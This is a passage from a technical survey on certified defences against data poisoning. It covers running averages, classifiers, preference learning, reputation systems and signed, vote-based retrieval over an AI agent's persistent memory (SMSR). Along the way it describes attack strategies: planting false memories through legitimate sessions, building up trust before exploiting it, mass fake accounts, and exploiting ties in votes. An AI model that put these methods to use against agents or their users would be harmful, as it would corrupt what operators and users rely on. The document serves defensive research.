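This is a weighted average of |μ| and εR, so regularisation reduces it only when the true value is less than εR from zero (0.5 in the example). An operator could instead regularise toward a value estimated from vetted data, which would help if the true value is within 0.5 of that estimate.

The learning rate changes only how fast the mean moves, as with the clipped average. With η = 0.01, the mean covers 95% of the distance in about 300 inputs without regularisation and in about 150 with σ = 1. Regularisation reduces the displacement but lets the attacker reach it sooner.

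Some learners instead pull each new estimate towards the previous one. If the new estimate minimises its squared distance from the latest input plus h times its squared distance from the previous estimate, the result is an ordinary running average with η = 1/(1 + h). A larger h slows the attacker down, but the long-run shift is still εR.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study this second kind of pull in models that train on a sequence of tasks. If an attacker who knows the current model poisons a fixed share of the tasks and can shift the data in a consistent direction, no method of this type can guarantee that the model's error goes to zero. This agrees with the simple average, where a constant ε leaves a constant error. The error need not grow without limit. Hu and Duan prove convergence when the attacker poisons only a limited number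 of tasks and the defender uses a check that compares consecutive updates. They also prove it when the attacker's changes are limited in size and average out to zero.

### Squared error and added noise

An estimate that is too high half the time and too low the other half can be right on average, so the long-run mean may not reveal large swings. For mean estimation, Bose and colleagues use the squared distance from the honest mean as the loss, which counts errors in both directions. They restrict λ to quadratic functions, which makes finding the best one a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

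The calculation can be done by hand for a single number. The table uses ε = 5%, R = 10, no regularisation, and honest inputs with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Learning rate η | Squared error if the attacker always sends 10 | Best quadratic certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The worst possible attack lies somewhere between the two columns. At a higher learning rate, each hostile input moves the estimate more. An attacker who watches can push the estimate further in whichever direction it has already moved, which may explain part of the gap at η = 0.1.

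The paper's defence adds random noise to every update. In an experiment with 20-dimensional data, Bose and colleagues fitted the noise to 10 simulated distributions, tested it on 50 others, and reported much lower error than without a defence. Their theorem does not explain this result. For a single number θ with λ(θ) = aθ², noise of variance S adds aη²S to the certificate, and a must be positive, so noise can only make the guarantee worse. The theorem's matrix condition also cannot hold as printed, apparently because of a sign error. Regularisation has a much clearer justification as a defence.

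### Linear classifiers and the gap to real attacks

A linear classifier multiplies each of an input's features by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes or no depending on the sign of the sum. Bose and colleagues train the weights θ on the hinge loss, which is zero for clearly correct answers and grows steadily as answers get worse. They also use regularisation of strength σ, which pulls the weights towards zero. Because they scale all feature vectors to length 1 or less, the weight vector cannot be longer than 1/σ. This alone limits the loss to 1 + 1/σ, even if every input is hostile. But for the values of σ they tried, from 0.003 to 0.06, that limit is between about 18 and 334, while a classifier with all weights at zero has a loss of 1.

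A quadratic λ gives a tighter bound, but the classifier's update is harder to handle than an average's. The classifier learns from an example only if it gets the example wrong or is not confident enough, so each example has a variable that is 1 if the classifier learns from it and 0 if not. Bose and colleagues let these variables take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem solvable and keeps the bound valid, but the bound is looser.

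The experiments tested the classifier on pairs of classes from three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. A pretrained network first reduced each image to about 30 numbers. The attacker controlled 1% to 5% of the inputs and used one of three attacks. In two, the attacker calculated which input would raise the loss most given the current weights. In the third, the attacker flipped the label of an arbitrary example.

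The loss under the strongest attack was always below the certificate. The paper plots the gap but doesn't state its size. The certificate may overstate the worst possible loss, or the attacks may have been too weak to reach it. The two stronger attacks looked only one step ahead, whereas the certificate also covers attackers who plan further.

Bose and colleagues also trained a linear reward model on HelpSteer, a dataset of chatbot answers that people scored for qualities such as helpfulness. A reward model predicts such scores, and developers use the predictions to train language models. Badly chosen values of η and σ led to both a high certificate and more successful attacks, so the certificate seems useful for choosing settings.

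To use these certificates, an operator needs to know the distribution of honest data, which is rarely possible in advance. Bose and colleagues therefore choose η and σ on similar tasks. For example, they used four other pairs of digits to choose the settings for telling 1s from 7s. This is a sensible way to choose settings, but a certificate computed for one distribution guarantees nothing about a different one.

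The certificate bounds only the average loss, and only if the attacker's share is the same at every step. It doesn't cover bursts, which were already a problem for the running average. An attacker may also need the model to fail on just one day. A model that fails completely on one day in 100 and works perfectly otherwise has an average loss of only 1% of the maximum.

### Preference data and language models

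Bose and colleagues leave deep networks trained on human feedback to future work. Later results on preference learning, in which people pick the better of two answers, cover parts of the problem.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that keeps collecting comparisons while an attacker flips some of them. They bound the learner's total shortfall against the best possible policy, and the bound grows in proportion to the total corruption, C. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) has a similar result for a simpler problem, in which the attacker changes the feedback after seeing what the learner did. There the corruption adds roughly dC to the shortfall, where d is the number of features. An earlier lower bound shows that no method can avoid an increase of this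 order.

A bound of this kind weakens gradually with each hostile item. If an attacker corrupts a constant share of the feedback, C keeps growing, so the total harm is unbounded. The average harm per round is still bounded, as in the certificates of Bose and colleagues. Both results depend on a limited set of features and don't cover all the parameters of a language model.

Ghitu and Wicker do certify full language models trained on preferences, but only for data poisoned once. They trained 20 copies of each of three small models on separate parts of a preference dataset. With their best voting method, they could guarantee that nine hostile comparisons would not change the first token of the answer (a word or part of one) for 42% to 62% of prompts, depending on the model. Ten hostile comparisons can turn even a unanimous vote into a tie. The vote did much better against an actual attack that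 manipulated 10% of the data, which succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and at most 6% of the time against the 20 copies.

Regularisation has the same trade-off in preference learning as it does for an average. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), it can limit how far flipped comparisons move a language model, but it also makes the model differ from one trained normally on clean data.

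### Limiting time instead of number

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit when an attacker can be active and allow any number of hostile items. They use each item's arrival date, which they assume the attacker can't fake. Their defence trains a separate classifier on each month's data and takes a vote among the most recent classifiers.

Suppose 24 monthly classifiers vote on a headline, and 20 say "politics" and four say "travel". A seven-month attack can change at most seven votes, so politics still wins by 13 to 11, even if the attacker adds millions of fake headlines in those months. A nine-month attack could change the result. If each classifier trained on three months of data, a five-month attack would reach seven of them.

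Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017 in 41 categories. With 24 monthly classifiers, the guarantee held for a sizeable share of test headlines if the attack had started at most 8 to 11 months earlier, or had lasted at most 6 to 9 months. Voting reduced accuracy only slightly, but even the best single classifier was right only 54% of the time.

The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned months contain, so watching the classifiers gives the attacker no obvious advantage, provided that honest people keep writing the same headlines. But it gives no protection against an attacker who keeps poisoning the data every month, and a few well-chosen headlines each month might be enough to corrupt all 24 classifiers. If the attacker stops, the damage lasts at most two years, because by then the last poisoned classifier has left the vote.

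### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy was designed to hide whether a particular person's data is in a dataset. A differentially private learner is randomized so that changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^γ, where γ is the privacy parameter (usually written ε, which here stands for the attacker's share). Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) showed in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* that this bound also limits what a hostile record can do.

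If the attacker changes k records, the limit applies k times in a row, so the factor is at most

e^(kγ)

The table shows what this means at γ = 0.1 for an outcome that has a probability of 0.1% with clean data.

| Hostile records | Largest factor | Largest probability of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 148 | 15% |
| 70 | 1,097 | no limit |

This is a budgeted bound that weakens exponentially, so it works against a few hostile records but not against a constant share of a large dataset. With a million records and ε = 1%, the factor is e^1000.

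The bound applies to behaviour as well as to stored state. For example, the same factor limits the probability that the agent pays a fraudulent invoice, even if the operator doesn't know which small changes in state would cause the payment. This holds as long as the agent acts on the protected state and doesn't read the original records again.

Many practical learners have a weaker form of privacy that adds a small probability δ to the limit for each record. With δ = 1 in 100,000, γ = 0.1 and 50 hostile records, an outcome that was impossible with clean data can reach a probability of 1.4%. Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of private learner and succeeded when they could change enough records but did less damage than the theory allows.

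A lower γ gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise. Suppose an agent averages 1,000 delivery times, each clipped to a range 10 days wide. Fifty hostile reports can move this average by at most half a day. Keeping the factor for those fifty reports at 2.7 requires a γ of 0.02, and the standard method then adds noise with an average size of half a day. The noise needed for the privacy guarantee therefore makes the average about as inaccurate as the attack could.

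Ma and colleagues assume the attacker knows the data and the algorithm but not the random noise. But an agent that responds to the public after every update may reveal something about its earlier noise, which the attacker can use. *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2021) notes that guarantees for data streams fixed in advance are weaker than those for streams an attacker chooses along the way. An agent with public users needs the stronger kind.

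Repeated contributions weaken the guarantee in two ways. If the learner processes the same record several times and carries its state forward, the privacy losses add up. At γ = 0.1, processing a record 30 times raises its factor from 1.1 to 20. One person can also send many records. At the same γ, someone who posts once a day for a year has a factor of e^36.5, which is too large to be a useful limit.

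User-level privacy deals with repeated posting by treating everything one user sends as a single unit. *Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Privacy* (2022) provides it for a running average to which the same users contribute repeatedly. Ten hostile users at γ = 0.1 then have a combined factor of 2.7, whether they post once or every day for years. But if an attacker can open 70 accounts, the factor is again the one in the last row of the table.

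## Rating systems that limit what each account can change

Shops, news sites and app stores keep scores and recommendations that anyone with an account can change. Like an agent's memory, these are persistent state built from untrusted input. Accounts are usually free, so a bound that assumes the attacker controls a share ε means little until we know what ε is a share of.

Digg was a website where users voted for news stories. In *DSybil*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009) counted 496,622 users in a year of Digg data but an average of only 1,239 votes per story. An attacker with 1,240 extra accounts would have held 0.25% of all accounts but could have cast just over half of the votes on an average story. A rule that tolerates any attacker with a minority of the votes would therefore have failed on that story, even though the attacker held so few of the site's accounts.

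Most of the schemes below give an account more influence only if its past ratings proved useful, and none is designed to identify fake accounts.

### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a rule they introduced in 2007, which treats every rating as a small bet. Take one user who receives recommendations. The system predicts how likely this user is to like an item and adjusts the prediction whenever another account rates the item. The rule works as follows:

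- Every account starts with a stake of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand and c is the total damage the operator will accept.
- When an account rates an item, the system moves its prediction towards that rating, but never so far that the added error could exceed the account's stake.
- Later the user tries the item and reports whether they liked it. The system calculates how much the account's rating reduced or increased the prediction's error, and adds that amount to the stake or subtracts it.

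Each account's stake starts at c/n, rises by exactly the good the account does, and falls by exactly the harm. The stake can never fall below zero, because no single rating can reduce it by more than its full amount. So an account can do at most c/n more harm than good, and n accounts together can do at most c more harm than good, however long they stay.

Suppose the error is the squared distance between the prediction and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the user likes the item and 0 if not. An account with stake s moves the prediction a fraction s of the way to its own rating, and all the way once s reaches 1. If an account starts with a stake of 0.001 and keeps correctly recommending items whose prediction was 0.5 before its rating, its stake grows by about half with each rating at first, and it reaches full influence after 19 ratings. It would need about 17 more ratings if its starting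 stake were 1,000 times smaller.

Limiting what each account can change also makes the system largely ignore an honest expert's first ratings. Resnick and Sami prove that the information it discards from each honest rater, added up over all items, is at most of order log(n/c), where n is the number of fake accounts an attacker controls and c is the most damage those accounts can do to the system's predictions. They also prove that any system with the same protection must discard this much in the worst case.

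Some random guessers will look like experts. On yes-or-no questions, about one guesser in 1,000 gets ten answers right in a row, and about one in a million gets 20. The more accounts an attacker may have, the longer the record the system must require before it trusts anyone. It would have to ignore honest raters completely to withstand an unlimited number of accounts.

The influence limiter therefore gives a budgeted bound, with a budget of n accounts. An attacker who keeps opening new accounts will use up that budget, even if the system has already reduced the old accounts' stakes to zero.

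### DSybil

Yu and colleagues allow an unlimited number of fake accounts over time and limit only how many can vote on the same item, a number they call M, but they assume more about honest users. Each item must be either good or bad for a given reader, and some honest users, called guides, must share the reader's taste and rarely vote for bad items. D is the smallest number of guides who together have voted for a large share of the good items, such as 60%.

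In DSybil, accounts start with no trust. If a story's voters together hold enough trust to pass a threshold, DSybil recommends it. If no story passes, DSybil picks one at random. When a random pick turns out to be good, DSybil first gives newcomers who voted for it a share of a small fixed amount of trust, then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it. When any recommended story turns out to be bad, its voters lose half their trust.

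Voters earn nothing for a good story that passed the threshold, because the reader would have found it without more votes. Without this rule, M fake accounts could vote for every good story for a while, and each could then cause one bad recommendation.

With the rule, the expected number of bad recommendations is at most of order D log M. Whenever a random pick is a good story that a guide voted for, that guide's trust doubles. After about log M doublings, the guide's vote alone can push a story past the threshold. This limits the number of random picks, which are the only way attackers can earn trust. Yu and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a bound of lower order.

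Suppose five guides cover 60% of the good stories, half of all stories are good, and each story can attract ten billion fake votes. The formula then gives about 1,200 bad recommendations in total, and 1,000 times as many fake votes would add only about 330. This total is a ceiling as long as the same guides keep voting. If guides leave and others replace them, D grows and the total can grow with it.

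Using the Digg data, Yu and colleagues considered a reader whose taste only 1% of users share. Fewer than five guides covered 60% of the stories, because a few people vote far more than everyone else. If all users had voted equally often, covering the same share would have taken about 240 guides. They calculated that with ten billion fake votes per story, at most about 12% of the reader's recommendations would be bad if the attack began on the first day, and about 4% if it began after a month. The data did not show which stories people disliked, so they assumed that half of each day's stories were bad.

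### Christiano's reputation protocol

In some communities, users interact directly and can be harmed by those interactions. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) models this with N users over T rounds. In each round, two users get a chance to interact and do so only if both agree. Each then gains or loses up to ρ and sees only their own result.

In Christiano's example, members of a community do each other favours. For each favour, the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains slightly more than 1 on average, but any single favour brings either nothing or a large benefit. A receiver who gets nothing can't tell whether the favour failed or the giver never did it.

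For every pair of users, the protocol stores the probability that it will let them interact. All the probabilities start at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm adjusts them slightly, and it is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any fixed rule for adjusting them. One such rule shifts the probabilities so that honest users interact with each other and not with anyone else. The honest users therefore can't do much worse than they could by dealing only with each other, because this rule would then have done much better than the algorithm. The same argument works for every possible group of users, so the protocol doesn't need to know who is honest.

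Christiano proves that the honest users' combined payoff falls short of what they would have earned by always dealing with one another, and with no one else, by at most the order of

ρ · (N·T²)^(1/3)

The theorem requires at least one of these conditions: users can pay each other, only one side of each interaction has anything at stake, or honest partners gain equally on average.

With k rounds per user, T is kN and the formula becomes ρ·N·k^(2/3). Each added dishonest user can therefore reduce the honest users' total payoff by up to the order of ρ·k^(2/3). Christiano proves that no protocol can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of ρ·k^(1/2). Roughly, this is because the sum of k random payoffs of size ρ differs from its average by about ρ·k^(1/2), so a user who does that much damage in total can look like an unlucky honest one. The table ignores constant factors.

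| Rounds per user, k | Upper limit on damage per dishonest user | Damage no protocol can rule out | Upper limit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22ρ | 10ρ | 0.22ρ |
| 1,000 | 100ρ | 32ρ | 0.10ρ |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000ρ | 1,000ρ | 0.01ρ |

The total damage has no upper limit, but the damage per round shrinks towards zero. If honest interactions bring a steady gain, that gain eventually outweighs the damage.

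This may take a long time when most users are dishonest, because the whole loss falls on a few honest users. If only 10% of users are honest, the average honest user's loss per round is up to ten times the figure in the last column. After 1,000 rounds per user that limit is ρ per round, which is no protection, and after a million it is 0.1ρ.

In *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017), the extra loss per user falls to about √(kε) in the simplest setting, where ε is the share of dishonest users. If the system also knows who is friends with whom, ε can instead be the share of honest users' friends who are dishonest. This helps against mass-produced accounts, because befriending 1,000 honest people is harder than opening 1,000 accounts in a day.

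### Distortion in collaborative filtering

Collaborative filtering recommends products that similar users liked. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) studies a class of algorithms called linear. A linear algorithm predicts a user's ratings with a mixture of two models, one learned from honest accounts and one from fake accounts. It doesn't need to know which accounts are fake, because the mixture follows from how it combines the data. Before the user has rated anything, the models have weights 1−ε and ε. With each new rating, weight shifts toward the model that predicted it better.

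After the user has rated n products, the average distortion of the predictions is at most

(1/n) · ln(1/(1−ε))

Distortion is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability forecasts differ. The mixture gives any sequence of ratings at least 1−ε times the probability that honest data alone would give it, so the logarithm of the honest-data probability divided by the mixture's is at most ln(1/(1−ε)). These logarithms add up across products, so this limit applies to all n predictions together.

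In Yan and Van Roy's example, a system that is right 80% of the time without manipulation can still be right 75% of the time when 10% of ratings are fake, if each user first rates 21 products. The table applies the same formula to larger shares of fake ratings.

| Share of fake ratings | Ratings needed from each user |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21 |
| 50% | 139 |
| 90% | 461 |
| 99% | 921 |

Even an overwhelming majority of fakes only delays good predictions, because the user's own ratings eventually show which model fits. But the guarantee is an average over products, so an attacker targeting one product could concentrate all the distortion on it. With 10% fake ratings, the formula would allow a shift of up to 23 percentage points in the predicted chance that the user likes that product.

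Nearest-neighbour algorithms, which base each prediction on the few most similar users, don't have this guarantee. Fake accounts can stay among a user's neighbours while honest ones drop out. When Yan and Van Roy added fake ratings to Netflix data, a nearest-neighbour algorithm far exceeded the bound, while the two other algorithms they tested stayed below it. An agent that reads only the few memory entries most similar to a request works in much the same way, and Dong and colleagues' attack on shared memories exploited this.

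### Two fake reviews

An attacker may not need many accounts if the items have few ratings. *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) simulated a site with 50 items, where users prefer to try items with high displayed averages and then rate them. A single malicious reviewer gave the worst item the highest rating and the best item the lowest.

The damage was greatest when the items had few honest reviews beforehand, as we would expect from the averages. If an item has two reviews averaging 2 stars, one fake 5-star review raises its average to 3, but if it has ten reviews with the same average, the fake raises it only to 2.27. Rating many items dishonestly did less harm than rating just these two, because it partly evened out the differences in visibility that the attack relied on.

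The simulation also shows that an attack can reduce the number of honest ratings that should correct it. A fake low rating drives users away from a good item, so fewer of them rate it and the average recovers slowly. Adding some users who prefer poorly rated items helped, but it did more to stop bad items from rising than to restore good ones.

The influence limiter would have given the malicious reviewer almost no influence. But on a new site, every honest reviewer is a newcomer too, so at first no one's reviews would count for much.

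### The price of a new account

An attacker who can easily replace accounts can avoid most of the penalties for bad behaviour. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 interactions under Christiano's protocol and the upper limit is exact. One account can do about 100ρ of damage, while ten accounts with 100 interactions each can do about 215ρ. Using a new account for every interaction raises the limit to 1,000ρ, the most damage that 1,000 interactions could do in any case. Christiano therefore assumes that identities are verifiable.

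With the influence limiter, an operator can calculate how much accounts must cost to make an attack unprofitable. If one unit of prediction error is worth $500 to an attacker and the starting stake is 0.001, a new account is worth at most 50 cents, so an attack loses money if accounts cost more than that.

Fake accounts are difficult to limit in practice. Yu and colleagues note that fees and identity checks drive honest users away, and that attackers can repost picture puzzles on their own websites for other people to solve. Because DSybil needs only a loose limit on fake votes, they suggest that once an item's votes pass a very high threshold, each account should have to complete a computing task that takes one minute a week. By their estimate, casting ten billion votes on one story would then take about a million hijacked computers. The task has to recur because otherwise an attacker could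 stockpile accounts in advance.

### Earning trust in order to spend it

A patient attacker can behave well until an account has influence, then use that influence to do harm. A trial period does little to prevent this. If new accounts must vote for ten good stories, an attacker will do that and then cheat. Yu and colleagues add that these ten votes don't benefit the reader, because the system ignores votes from accounts on trial.

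The influence limiter requires an attacker to do nearly as much good as harm, but the attacker can choose where to do each. An account could improve predictions for 50 cheap films and then use all the influence it has earned to promote an expensive camera. The operator could weight errors by what they cost the user, so that good advice about films earns little influence over cameras.

A less obvious weakness is that an account earns credit for information that others were about to supply. Suppose an attacker in the simple version above has a stake of 2. The attacker is the first to rate four items and rates them correctly, moving each prediction from 0.5 to the right answer and earning 0.25 each time. On a fifth item, the attacker waits until honest raters have moved the prediction all the way to the right answer, then moves it to the opposite one. The attacker loses 1 for this, which returns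 the stake to 2, and can then repeat the process.

Honest raters alone would have got all five items right. With the attacker, one in five is wrong for as long as the attack continues, even though the limiter calculates that the attacker has done no net harm. The limit of c applies only to the immediate effect of each rating, not to how far the predictions end up from where honest ratings alone would have put them. Resnick and Sami leave indirect effects on later predictions to future work, and Yu and colleagues criticise rewards for early votes for a similar reason.

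DSybil withstands this strategy better because its bound on bad recommendations covers accounts that vote honestly for a time. Attackers can gain only a limited amount of trust each time DSybil randomly picks a good story, and they lose part of their trust with every bad story they push past the threshold.

Under Christiano's protocol, an attacker can take back whatever they gave to honest users, plus an amount on the order of ρ·k^(2/3), but honest users still end up nearly as well off as if they had dealt only with one another. In linear collaborative filtering, an attacker prepares best by having fake accounts imitate honest users on every product except the one the attacker wants to promote. The fake accounts then keep their weight, and all the permitted distortion falls on that product.

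### What an agent would need

These schemes would work best for an agent that receives many similar claims and soon learns which were true. Delivery estimates are a good example, because the agent can check each one when the parcel arrives. The agent could give each source a small stake and increase that stake with every accurate estimate.

A message that a supplier's bank details have changed is much harder to handle. The agent learns whether the message is true only after paying, and one payment may be all the attacker wants. Measuring stakes in money would help, because a source could then influence a $100,000 payment only after its earlier information had saved the operator about that much. But few honest sources would ever qualify.

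When feedback is delayed, a source can risk the same stake on many claims at once. For example, an agent might act on 50 of the source's claims before it learns whether any of them was true. To prevent this, the agent would have to set aside part of the stake for each open claim, which would also slow down honest sources.

The agent must also be able to tell how much each claim changed the result. This is easy when a rating moves a number, but the effects of text entries don't simply add up. A rule that measures each entry's effect by what changes when it is removed would count nothing for two identical hostile entries, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

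*Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) proves a stronger bound for users who choose among advisers and share their results, and it holds even if most users are dishonest. But the scheme needs even more information, because after each choice the user has to learn how well every adviser would have done. An agent that follows one of three suggested repairs usually finds out only whether that repair worked.

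Finally, these systems depend on feedback from users. The influence limiter and DSybil calculate trust separately for each user from that user's own reports, so someone who lies about outcomes mostly spoils their own recommendations. An agent with one memory for all its users loses this protection, because an attacker could plant a claim from one account and confirm it from another. The operator could keep separate trust records for each user, but a support agent that meets most customers only once would never collect enough feedback to trust anyone.

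## Answering by vote over random samples of stored memories

An agent with no record of which sources are reliable can still limit the influence of a hostile memory by answering the same question several times, each time using a different random sample of its memories, and taking a vote. Most of the samples leave out the hostile memory, so it affects only the answers based on the others. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) applies this idea to agents with persistent memory and calculates how often an attacker can win the vote.

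### Signing, sampling and voting

SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval) first adds a signature to each memory the agent stores in the normal way. The server computes the signature from the text, the session and the time, using a secret key. When the agent later looks for memories, it ignores any without a valid signature. This stops an attacker who adds entries directly to the database. In Sharma's tests, such entries misled an undefended agent in 93–100% of cases and never misled an agent that checked signatures.

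A signature shows only that a memory came in by the normal route, which is open to any user. If a user talks the agent into a false claim, as in the MINJA attack, the agent itself signs the claim. When signatures were the only defence, hostile entries from legitimate users still succeeded in 93–100% of cases.

SMSR therefore adds a vote:

- The agent retrieves the m signed memories most similar to the question.
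- It draws k of them at random and answers from those alone.
- A judge, which is another call to a language model, labels the answer correct, malicious or neither.
- After several rounds, the agent returns an answer that has the most common label.

Sharma used m = 20, k = 5 and five rounds, so each question takes ten model calls instead of one.

### Earlier votes over retrieved documents

SMSR builds on two defences for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, such as AI search engines. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which splits the retrieved passages into separate groups and answers from each group alone. If each group holds one passage, each hostile passage controls at most one vote, as in Ghitu and Wicker's vote among separately trained models, so hostile passages cannot overturn a large enough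 lead.

Free-text answers are harder to count than multiple-choice ones, so one version of RobustRAG counts keywords and writes its final answer from the common ones. In most tests, one of ten passages was hostile. RobustRAG answered 71% of questions in the RealtimeQA question set correctly without an attack. Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions, whatever the hostile passages contained.

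*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If the software judged every pair correctly and hostile documents were in the minority, this set would contain exactly the honest ones. For long lists of documents, it draws random samples that favour the more reliable sources. If hostile documents hold 10% of the total weight, a sample of two contains no hostile documents with probability 0.9², or 0.81. The paper's bound gives a probability of about 98% that at least half of 20 such samples are clean. SMSR's certificate uses nearly the same argument.

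Sharma objects that both systems assume a fixed document collection and a known number of hostile documents among those retrieved, whereas an agent's memory keeps growing and attackers can write to it. But SMSR's certificate also depends on how many of the retrieved entries are hostile.

### The certificate

Suppose t of the m retrieved memories are hostile. A sample of k memories contains none of them with probability

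C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 20 memories, one of them hostile, and samples of five, this is 15/20, or 0.75. Each sample is therefore contaminated with probability 0.25. The attacker gains nothing by making the hostile memory match the question better than the others do, because the agent draws from the 20 with equal probability.

Sharma then assumes the worst, that every contaminated sample produces the attacker's answer. To win a majority of five, the attacker needs at least three contaminated samples. This happens with probability

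10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ = 0.104

The bound rises quickly with the number of hostile memories.

| Hostile memories among 20 | Share of samples contaminated | Bound on the attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 45% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 60% | 68.4% |
| 4 | 72% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 81% | 94.7% |

Taking more samples helps only while fewer than half of them are contaminated. With one hostile memory, taking 11 samples reduces the bound from 10.4% to 3.4%. With two, it reduces the bound only from 40% to 36%, and with three it raises the bound from 68% to 76%. For samples of five from a large set, half the samples are contaminated when about 13% of the retrieved memories are hostile. A plain median would tolerate almost 50%. Smaller samples would tolerate more hostile memories, but the model would have less to read each time.

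Retrieving more memories also helps. To keep the bound at or below 10%, the agent has to retrieve 21 memories if one is hostile, 39 if two are and 57 if three are, or about 19 per hostile memory. (Sharma writes that with five or more hostile memories no value of m helps, but the formula gives a bound just under 10% at m = 93.)

The same arithmetic applies to honest information that appears in only one memory. When m = 20, that memory is in 25% of samples, so it appears in a majority of the five samples only 10.4% of the time. At m = 93, it is in about 5% of samples. If nothing else in the store answers the question, the agent will usually say it doesn't know. Like Krum and the median, the vote would usually miss a recall notice stored only once, and it works best for facts the agent has stored many times.

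### Random samples or separate groups

Sharma prefers random samples to RobustRAG's separate groups because a persistent attacker can eventually place an entry in every group. For one or two hostile memories, though, separate groups are better. Suppose the agent shuffles its 20 retrieved memories and splits them into five groups of four. Two hostile memories can reach at most two groups, so at least three of the five answers are unaffected by them.

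The table gives the probability that hostile memories reach at least three of the five answers.

| Hostile memories among 20 | Random samples of five (SMSR) | Random samples of four | Separate groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 40.2% | 26.4% | 0% |
| 3 | 68.4% | 51.6% | 56.1% |
| 4 | 86.0% | 72.4% | 85.9% |

All three methods need five answers from the model. Random samples of four do better than separate groups once there are three hostile memories, but by then the attacker wins about half the time in the worst case. The agent has to shuffle the memories before dividing them into groups, because if it groups neighbours in the ranking, an attacker with three hostile memories may be able to get them into different groups.

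### Attack success in the tests

Sharma tested SMSR with 15 questions about the policies of an invented company, such as how much an employee may spend without the finance chief's approval. The attacker was a legitimate user who stored a memory containing a false answer. Sharma ran each question 30 times, so each row with a measured result covers 450 trials.

| Honest memories in the store | Hostile memories | Bound | Measured attack success |
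|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The measured rates are close to the bounds, so the model must have followed the hostile memory nearly every time a sample contained it. The rates also show that a new agent with few memories gets little protection. With the larger store, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time against both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as we would expect if both models follow whatever they read and the random draw decides the outcome.

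Sharma also ran a live version in which the attacker only sent queries and the agent wrote the hostile memory itself. The agent retrieved that memory in all 150 trials. It misled the undefended agent in 65.3% of them, and SMSR reduced this to 5.3%. The undefended rate was lower than in the main test partly because the agent rejected implausible claims in three of the 15 scenarios.

The defence counts as successful even when the agent says it doesn't know, so a failed attack doesn't mean that the user got the right answer. On questions without an attack, accuracy was 90% for the undefended agent and 85% for SMSR. Sharma ran 80 such trials over four configurations, so if each configuration had 20, the difference is a single question. These figures appear alongside the results for the store of 10 memories, where each honest memory is in half of the samples. The loss could be larger at m = 20,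 where each honest memory is in only a quarter of them.

### Counting votes in free text

The judge labels the answers because answers with the same meaning rarely have the same wording. If two samples lead to "the limit is $50,000" and three lead to differently worded versions of "I don't know", a vote that compares exact strings picks the false answer by two votes to one. Sharma calls this the consistent minority effect. In one run of the 15 scenarios with the smaller store, the attacker won 93.3% of votes that compared strings and 13.3% of votes that compared labels, with both methods counting the same five answers in each scenario. The string figure comes from only 15 votes, and the label figure rose to 37.8% over 450 trials, so the true gap is smaller than in this run.

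The proof assumes that the attacker needs more than half of the votes, but SMSR returns the most common of three labels. Two contaminated samples can therefore produce a tie if the clean ones split, for example with two malicious votes, two correct and one neither. The published algorithm doesn't specify how to break ties. If ties always went to the attacker, one hostile memory would win the vote at most 36.7% of the time, which is the probability of at least two contaminated samples, instead of 10.4%. If the agent broke ties at random, the limit would be 23.5%.

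Ties may have affected the results. When Sharma paraphrased the hostile entries instead of repeating one text, the attack succeeded in 43.1%, 83.1% and 96.2% of trials with one, two and three entries. All three rates are slightly above the bounds for the smaller store. Sharma attributes this to a tight bound and sampling noise, which is possible, but ties would also push the rates above the bounds.

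It is also unclear how a judge could label answers in a real deployment. The algorithm gives the judge only the question and the answer, and a language model cannot determine an invented company's spending limit from those. In the tests, each scenario came with the correct answer and the attacker's intended one, so the judge presumably had both. A deployed agent has no such list, and if it did, it could discard the malicious answers directly without a vote.

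A judge without that knowledge could still group answers that mean the same thing, but two matching false answers would then beat three honest ones that differ from one another. The operator can fix both this problem and ties by returning an answer only if at least three of the five agree in meaning, though the agent would then decline to answer more often. Under this rule the attacker needs three contaminated samples, as the proof assumes, provided the judge never counts an honest answer as agreeing with a false one.

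### A-MemGuard

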